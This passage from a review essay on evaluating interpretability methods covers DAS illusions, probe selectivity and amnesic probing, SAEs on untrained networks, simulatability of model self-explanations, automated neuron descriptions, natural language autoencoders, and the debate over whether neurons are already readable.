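| The direction DAS found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers can't read | 13.5% |
| The direction DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers. They concluded that the swap had created a signal in the MLP instead of revealing one that was already there, but that the direction in the residual stream was genuine.

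In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same check to h₃ in the toy network. After they removed the part of that direction with no effect on the output, the swap gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the right answer seemed to fail the check.

The figure of 1.8 depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues left it short. If we stretch it back to length 1, the swap gives 5 again, and so does the diagonal, because a network with a single output has only one direction left after the removal. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works.

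Their stronger, more general point is that a layer's activations vary in many directions, including some that later layers ignore, so a direction that tracks a real variable will often include an ignored part. They also note that one can describe the toy network as computing x − x + x, with the diagonal carrying one copy of x. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. But in GPT-2, the same reading would require nearly every MLP between two communicating components to contain a pair of signals that cancel out. They find that implausible, and I think they're right.

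Wu and colleagues also considered the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the swap in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. A researcher who required a high IIA would not have been misled. Later work suggests that this requirement isn't enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found swaps that reliably had the predicted effect but probably didn't use the model's own mechanism.

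One of their tests was about carrying in two-digit addition. If a model computes 27 + 64 = 91 and a swap sets the carry to zero, the model should answer 81. Rotations could not reliably produce this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The team then allowed a slightly more flexible linear map, which could also stretch and skew two of the dimensions, and the swaps worked much better.

Within those two dimensions, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction moved the answer up or down by 10. The map had joined the two. When the team deleted both dimensions, Llama still got 98.8% of sums right, down from 99.1%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, but the team could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying. With the same kind of map, they made the gender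 of a sentence's subject control whether another model preferred "is" or "are", even though English verbs don't change with gender.

### What the proposed repairs assume

The simplest repair is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that a network stores each variable along its own directions, so that replacing one variable leaves the others unchanged. The Pythia experiments give this some support, because the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task. Other researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. A circle fits in a plane, which a linear map can swap as a whole, but there is also evidence that recurrent networks store sequences in nonlinear ways. *Parasite Features* adds that even linear maps can be too permissive. It proves that a linear map can join two unrelated directions whenever the first separates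 the inputs clearly enough and the second controls the output, and that under stricter conditions a rotation can do the same.

Another approach is to prefer the simplest map that works. This assumes that later layers read a variable in a simple way, so a complicated map is probably computing something that the network doesn't. The assumption is plausible, and simpler maps became sufficient as Pythia's training went on. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Testing the map on new inputs helps detect memorisation, as it did with the unfamiliar names, but it doesn't detect every spurious map, since the ones in *Parasite Features* worked on held-out inputs.

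Comparing networks may narrow the choice further. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, then check whether the network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 0 if a network's own variants are always closer, and 1 if they are closer only half the time.

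They tried this on transformers they had built by hand to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The transformers used six algorithms, four that sorted the numbers and two that counted them. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the indirect object task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

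An explanation that fits one network but not its equivalents would then be suspect. The method assumes that networks with the same algorithm have activations that a linear transformation can convert into one another. It also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so any mistakes in finding the circuit affect its results. It doesn't help when maps are unrestricted, because then every explanation would fit every network that solves the task.

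Gauderis and colleagues start from the network's parts instead of from a proposed algorithm, and they require an accurate explanation of every component. Among decompositions that are accurate enough, they prefer the one with the shortest description, including the length of the translation from parts into human concepts. A translation that worked like a huge lookup table would therefore count heavily against an explanation. Their approach depends on networks being built from fairly simple, reusable parts. We can expect the shortest description to be understandable only if we also assume that the regularities a network uses tend to be ones people can grasp. Two quite different decompositions could still have equally short descriptions.

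*Evaluating Explanations* proposes choosing by explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The need is real, because two research teams had explained the same model, trained on an algorithmic task, by mechanisms that contradict each other. Simplicity is one such virtue, though its measures can disagree, as counting parts and counting bits did. The framework adds a third measure, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. Another virtue is being hard to vary, which the framework defines with the score

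hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation E gives to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score.

This rules out explanations whose parts can be adjusted to fit anything, but more than one explanation may remain. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2 · ReLU(x) − x both give the absolute value of x, and changing a sign in either formula makes it wrong. Using simplicity as a guide to the mechanism also assumes that networks store and process information economically. Sternberg's memory experiment is a reason not to assume this about brains, and Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation even in their tiny networks. They ask whether one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a completely different account.

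### When the survivors make the same predictions

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists can describe the motion of a planet with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different basic quantities but predict the same observations. If two explanations of a network agree about its behaviour on every input and under every intervention, choosing between them is mostly a matter of convenience. For example, one can say that h₃ in the three-unit network carries x, or that the network adds x, subtracts it and adds it again, and both accounts describe the same weights.

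Most of the rival explanations in these experiments agree about much less. They score equally well because the test covers only some inputs and interventions. For instance, two accounts of XOR that rely on different neurons can predict different effects from disabling one of those neurons in the full network. Further experiments can often distinguish between such rivals, and running them seems better than choosing by taste.

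How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the goal. Méloux and colleagues interpret part of Wu and colleagues' reply as arguing, on practical grounds, that a direction found by DAS is useful if it lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. Such a direction is enough for someone who only wants to change Llama's answers by 10. But someone who tried to stop Llama from carrying by deleting the two dimensions that seemed to hold the carry would find that it still added almost perfectly.

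## Whether the network uses what a probe finds

As with Llama's carry, a signal can be easy to find in a network that hardly needs it. Researchers had already argued about a simpler version of this problem, which concerns probes. A probe is a small model trained to read a property off a network's activations. Training one to recognise parts of speech takes four steps:

1. Collect sentences in which people have labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on.
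2. Run the network on these sentences and record its activations for each word at one layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the network.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new sentences.

At first, researchers took a probe's high accuracy to show that the network represents the property, and some used that accuracy to test ideas about how the network does its task. In 2016 Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once. But unlike a thermometer's reading, which should depend only on what is being measured, a probe's accuracy also depends on how much the probe itself can learn.

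### Accuracy that comes from the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability by giving probes a second task with meaningless labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

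selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and tested several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the probe to 10 units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and by about 12 points on the random ones, which suggests that the other units mostly helped it memorise labels.

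Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising the word itself, which is often enough to guess its part of speech. They also fed ELMo's word vectors, which represent each word without its context, into an untrained network. A linear probe on that network still reached 96.3% accuracy.

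*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption in control tasks that activations contain no information about the random labels. Its own type of probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of those tested, but the study's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, because the activations identify the word and the word determines its random label. A high control score may therefore partly reflect how easy it is to tell which word the network is processing. Low selectivity is still a good reason to distrust a probe, but its exact value is hard to interpret.

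### Properties the task doesn't need

Even a very selective probe shows only that the network encodes a property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that can't help with their task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one training set of about 70,000 sentence pairs, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task.

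Probes nevertheless distinguished past from present tense in these networks' activations 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures were almost the same, 80% to 83%, for networks trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Probes for whether the subject or the object was singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, but whether tense had varied in the training data still made little difference.

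They also built an artificial task in which a network had to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at a random place in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but probes detected it well above chance. Networks with smaller internal states kept less of this information. This makes sense because training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise a network for carrying irrelevant information if it has room.

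A probe's failure can therefore be more informative than its success. If a suitable probe can't find a property at some layer, later layers probably can't use it either, but they don't necessarily use a property that the probe does find.

### Removing the property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a network uses a property by removing it and checking whether the network did worse. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until probes did no better than always choosing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

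The table gives results for BERT's last layer, where it originally predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always choosing the commonest label | Words predicted after removing the property | Words predicted after removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
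| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find phrase boundaries, but deleting that information from the network didn't hurt its performance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the network uses the information. They also found no correlation between how accurately a probe found a property and how much removing that property hurt performance, though they tested just six properties and could have detected only a very strong correlation.

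The result for phrase boundaries comes from an unusually easy test, because BERT could see the words it had to predict. When the team hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random deletions lowered it only to 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. Removing phrase boundaries had the largest effect in the middle layers. BERT therefore seems to make some use of them, mostly before the last layer.

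The large effects may also be due partly to how many directions were deleted. To remove the grammatical relations between words, the team deleted 738 directions from activations that have only 768 dimensions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%, but even deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 12.3%.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, random deletions harmed word prediction more than deleting the property did. They then tried two more precise methods: mean projection, which deletes one direction per class based on the class averages, and the method introduced in *LEACE* (2023), which provably removes everything a linear probe could use. Removing the part of speech with these methods lowered word prediction by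 7 and 4 points, compared with 32 in the original study, while random deletions of the same size had almost no effect. These results still support the conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech, but most of the original effect probably came from removing other information.

A researcher can also remove too little. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that deleting the single direction a probe relies on doesn't remove the information the probe read, presumably because other directions carry it too. A network that performs just as well after the deletion may therefore still be using the property. Researchers can easily check whether the information remains by training a new probe on the altered activations.

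Canby, Davies and colleagues measured both kinds of error in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They altered BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, then used separate probes to check how completely it had changed and how much the same information about another noun had changed with it. No method was reliable at every layer, but changing singular to plural was much more reliable than erasing the distinction. This result favours swapping information, as interchange interventions do, over deleting it.

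### How researchers use probes now

Probes remain common, and recent studies often combine them with controls and interventions. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the network. Researchers now also design controls for specific shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into a run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main results beat their controls.

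*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compares its probes with ones trained on shuffled labels, and compares the effect of pushing activations along a probe's direction with the effect of random pushes. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) separates the question of whether a model's activations predict later events in a story from the question of whether changing the activations changes those events.

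A probe may also read a mixture of signals, only some of which the network uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that tells true statements from false ones in Gemma 2 9B. The study split the probe's direction into SAE features and ranked them twice, by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. The rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on matching the probe and 1% for random features. The probe's direction is therefore a poor guide to how the model decides, though the probe may still be good at telling true statements from false ones.

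### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

An SAE is also a trained tool that researchers fit to activations, so its scores may have similar problems. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper accepted at the ICLR conference in 2026, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three untrained versions:

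- one with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the average and spread of each weight matrix
- one with the same replacement everywhere except in the embeddings, which turn tokens into activations and activations into predictions
- the original model before its first training step

To score the features automatically, they had a language model describe each feature from texts where it was active. The language model then used the description to judge whether marks on other texts picked out the tokens that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar. But the scores fell almost to chance when each appearance of a token received fresh random numbers in place of its embedding.

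In the smaller models, however, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones, and earlier studies had found clear differences in one-layer transformers and in models trained on chess. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in random models most features still responded to only one or a few tokens. The descriptions were easy to verify in both cases, but a feature that is active on the word "bank" is a much less interesting discovery than a feature for an abstract idea.

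Loss recovered is a different sort of exception. A random network predicts text so badly that replacing its activations hardly changes its loss, which makes the score meaningless. This counts in favour of loss recovered, since a researcher can't use it to get an impressive result from a network that does nothing useful. KL doesn't have this protection, because an accurate SAE could presumably score well by preserving a random network's meaningless predictions.

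A similar score on a random network need not mean that the SAE has failed, because the random network has structure too. Suppose that an input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and D turns them into activations. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are still active, and only their directions have changed. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random networks can even make activations easier to describe with few features. An SAE that finds a feature for "bank" in a random network may be correct, because the network passes on which word it received.

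This is a good defence of SAEs as a way to describe activations. It doesn't support the claim that a high score shows what a network learned, since the structure may come from the text. To make that claim, researchers need to show what the trained network adds.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general test for this. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found "active" brain regions because it checked many places without correcting for chance. Causal abstraction produced a similar false positive when flexible maps gave untrained networks perfect scores.

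In the proposed test, a researcher applies the same method to many randomised copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 100 copies matches the real network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test changed the interpretation of some familiar results. At every layer of BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing, but the test couldn't distinguish any layer from the random copies. Each probe was trained and tested on only 1,000 sentences, so a larger experiment might find a difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers also contain this information, since much of it is already in the word embeddings and survives random layers. They failed because they didn't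 visibly improve on that starting point.

Probes for the latitude and longitude of places gave a clearer positive result. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, a probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. Probes on the trained final layers did significantly better than probes on random ones. So training improved the model's representation of place, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

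*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation more generally as an estimate that researchers make from limited data. They have to state which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they measure errors. The score for an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

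where D measures how far apart two answers are. Researchers should report the uncertainty in this score and any other explanations that do equally well. Probe accuracy, output fidelity and interchange intervention accuracy all fit the formula, with different questions. Nothing in it prevents a researcher from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation, but stating them lets readers notice.

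Whether a circuit predicts a network's outputs correctly can depend on which interventions the researcher tests. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output on every input when B is set to 0, and so does a circuit with only B when A is set to 0. Deleting the information from one unit therefore has no effect on the output, as with a module that has a backup. But if X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. If the tests include setting each unit to 1, only the circuit with both units predicts every output correctly.

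## Whether people can understand the explanation

An explanation could predict what a network does under every intervention and still be too long or too strange for anyone to follow. On one view, it would explain nothing, because explaining something means making someone understand it. ARC has dropped the requirement that people understand its explanations and designs them for algorithms to use, but most interpretability researchers hope that a person will read theirs and learn how the network works.

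People may accept an explanation because it sounds right. The law students easily understood the explanation that left out race, and they trusted the biased bail model after reading it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, which is roughly what causal faithfulness means. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld give the example of describing an activation as the model deciding to soften bad news, which sounds likely but could easily be false. An accurate description might also be written in a private code that no person could read.

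Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers should not judge faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation seems right. Anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Everyone else can only compare it with the reasons they would have given, which favours the wrong explanation whenever the model relies on the wrong features. For example, one classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An explanation that pointed to the animals' ears and snouts would have looked better than the true one. Jacovi and Goldberg also opposed scoring explanations by their resemblance to ones that people have written, which has the same flaw.

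### Forecasting a model's answers

Instead of asking people whether they like an explanation, researchers can test whether it helps them forecast what the model will do. In a simulatability study, an observer forecasts the model's answers both with and without the explanation, and the score is

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The subtraction removes what the observer could have guessed without the explanation. The gain is high only if the explanation contains information about the outputs and the observer can use it, so the score combines understanding with output prediction.

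*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted people's incomes from census data. In one test, participants studied examples with explanations, then predicted the model's answers to new inputs. They saw no explanations for the new inputs because those could have given the answers away. In the other, they saw an input with its answer and explanation, then predicted the answer to a slightly altered version. Hase and Bansal also balanced the model's right and wrong answers so that participants couldn't do well just by solving the task themselves.

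The study tested five kinds of explanation and found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with the census data, and a method that compares an input with typical examples helped with altered inputs. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings didn't even predict which ones helped. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice.

More recent work applies the test to the reasons that language models give for their own answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease. Each model answered and explained its answer. Five language models acted as observers and predicted its answer about another patient, whose profile differed in at most two features. The second patient came from the same dataset because invented changes can produce medically impossible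 cases. If the cases differ too much, the explanation may not help the observer predict the answer. For example, if a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, an observer can't tell whether it thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill without knowing what it believes about dollar bills.

An observer who is nearly always right has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

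normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the normalised gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or 33%. This is calculated like loss recovered, with the observer's accuracy without the explanation as the baseline.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. This was 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement, a measure called normalised gain. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But this could be knowledge of a model's general tendencies, such as how much weight it usually gives to age, rather than of the steps it took on one question.

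About 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to predict wrongly. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that when the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. The stated principle is plausible, and nothing in the first answer suggests it's false.

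Mayne and colleagues treat the gain as a measure of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model does in similar cases. But an unfaithful explanation could help too. As with the two sorting programs, a model could state a rule that fits its answers without using that rule to produce them. A high gain shows that an explanation is informative about the model's behaviour, which is valuable in itself, but we need separate evidence that it correctly describes how the model produced its answers.

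### Scoring descriptions of neurons and features

Simulatability can also test descriptions of single neurons, with the neuron's activations as the thing to forecast. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this at OpenAI in three steps:

1. GPT-4 read texts marked with a neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description of what activated it.
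2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some further text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The description's score depended on how closely the predicted activations rose and fell with the real ones.

Researchers now use similar methods on SAE features, and the cost has dropped. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. A model of about the same size wrote the descriptions, and they scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures.

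In a reply to Bushnaq (2024) in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Leo Gao proposed judging SAEs on two scales: how well they preserve the network's performance, and how well people can explain when each feature is active. He wanted explanations to be both necessary and sufficient. Explaining a feature as "French text" would fail if the feature were inactive on much French text, and "French recipes" would fail if it were also active on French news. An SAE would count as an improvement if it did better on one scale without doing worse on the other.

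A description can predict a neuron's activations well and still be wrong about what the neuron responds to. If a neuron detects apologies, and nearly all the apologies in the test texts come from companies, the description "corporate letters" may score well on those texts but fail on others. In later tests of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and there was little or no evidence that the neurons affected the model's behaviour as the descriptions implied.

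Knowing when a neuron is active may also not reveal what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to output "John", whether the name refers to the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

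The research group EleutherAI makes a different objection in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. The usual score depends on the feature, the model that describes it and the model that makes the predictions, so a low score doesn't show which of the three caused it. Nick Cammarata illustrates the problem in his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, with a neuron associated with the Titanic. The neuron seemed to have several unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool used to interpret it missed this because it used only the preceding words.

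EleutherAI addresses this by testing features without writing descriptions. For example, one can mix a text that doesn't activate a feature with several that do, and ask a judge to find the odd one out. If the judge can do this reliably, the activating texts have something recognisable in common, even if no one can put it into a sentence. This is a better way to compare two SAEs, but the combined score is the right one for someone who will rely on a written description and needs to know whether it works.

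### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, produce a description of a whole activation directly. An SAE compresses an activation into a few dictionary features that someone must then label. A natural language autoencoder compresses it into English, using two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation h where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short fragments of text about it.
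2. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the layer that h came from, reads only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Call its attempt ĥ.
3. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

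FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average would score 0. Šekrst and Geld report scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The Anthropic team kept it readable in two ways. Before the main training, they trained the verbalizer on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. During the main training, they penalized it for departing from the style of those summaries.

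In one test, Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, and the verbalizer's text indicated that Claude intended to end the line with "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

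Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction score shows only that a description identifies an activation. Suppose the verbalizer writes that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score. A description could therefore score well and still be wrong about what the model is doing.

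The Anthropic team's tests partly support this. Deleting a single true claim from a description hurt reconstruction most, deleting a related false claim hurt it less, and deleting an unrelated false claim hurt it least. The score therefore depends partly on whether the claims are true. But the trends were noisy, the claims were all about the input text rather than the model's reasoning, and the rate of invented details didn't fall during training.

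The objection is right about what the score can establish, but it matters less if researchers use the tool as the Anthropic team recommends, looking for recurring themes and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld suggest a way to do the checking with less work. A researcher rewrites one clause of the explanation and reconstructs the activation again. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is not evidence for that clause. If it does change, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activations, as in the rhyming test, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the clause implies.

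Even a successful check may not confirm every part of a description. In another test, the team edited a description to say that the model would be penalised, rather than rewarded, for even numbers, and the model's choices changed too. They took this as evidence of what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model might have responded to the inserted activation as it would to an instruction in its prompt. The test shows that the activation affects the choice, but it doesn't settle whether the activation should be called a belief.

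### Are most neurons already readable?

SAEs and natural language autoencoders both place another trained model between the reader and the network. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, thinks people can mostly do without the extra model. Researchers had turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Cammarata helped find the best-known examples of such neurons and now believes he and others misread them.

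One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars because it detected a V shape that they share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata thinks many other mixed responses arise because neurons branch out during training. In Cammarata's example, a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

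His main figure comes from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, he, Bills and colleagues had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by their loosest measure.

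These figures depend on what counts as one job. When the Titanic neuron is strongly active, the text is about the Titanic, but the neuron also activates weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata counts these as offshoots of one job. He acknowledges that the percentage changes with how many weak activations one includes, and with choices such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. He considers it more important to know why things share a neuron. That is reasonable, but a researcher who looks hard enough can find a link between most pairs of topics, so the claim needs tests that a far-fetched link would fail.

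In November, Cammarata's colleagues published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents experimented on neurons in a newer Qwen model and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team also ablated neurons and replaced their stronger activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

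The 73% is the more impressive result because it comes from using the description inside the network. Telling a neuron's texts from random ones is much easier. The description "ships" would probably be enough for the Titanic neuron. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons have unrelated functions.

Other teams have found support for part of the case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of SAE features. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, though the same neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts.

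Critics mostly object to Cammarata's conclusions about whole networks. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. He also thinks it uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Cammarata accepts that the result isn't a full solution and that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

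Readable parts may not be enough if there are too many of them. Tigges and colleagues had found that removing the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they studied raised their model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in 23 open models and counted the neurons that each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to find out why a model chose one word. The study doesn't test the 90% figure, but inneratom-ai plans to do that next.

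The choice of texts also matters. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself. Interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, and ordinary text contains little of it. The post also proposes that an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt. Simulatability studies make the same comparison, but researchers have mostly not applied it to descriptions of neurons.

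### When the reader is another AI system

In most of the recent tests, no person reads the explanation. Mayne and colleagues used language models as the observers, and language models also wrote and judged the neuron descriptions. This is often the only practical choice, because paying people to read millions of descriptions would be too expensive. But the scores then show how well a description works for a language model, and the same description might not help a person, who may lose patience or lack background knowledge that the model has. In natural language autoencoders, the reconstructor could even learn to use text that means nothing to people. Researchers who claim that people can understand an explanation therefore need to compare automated scores with human ones, as EleutherAI did.

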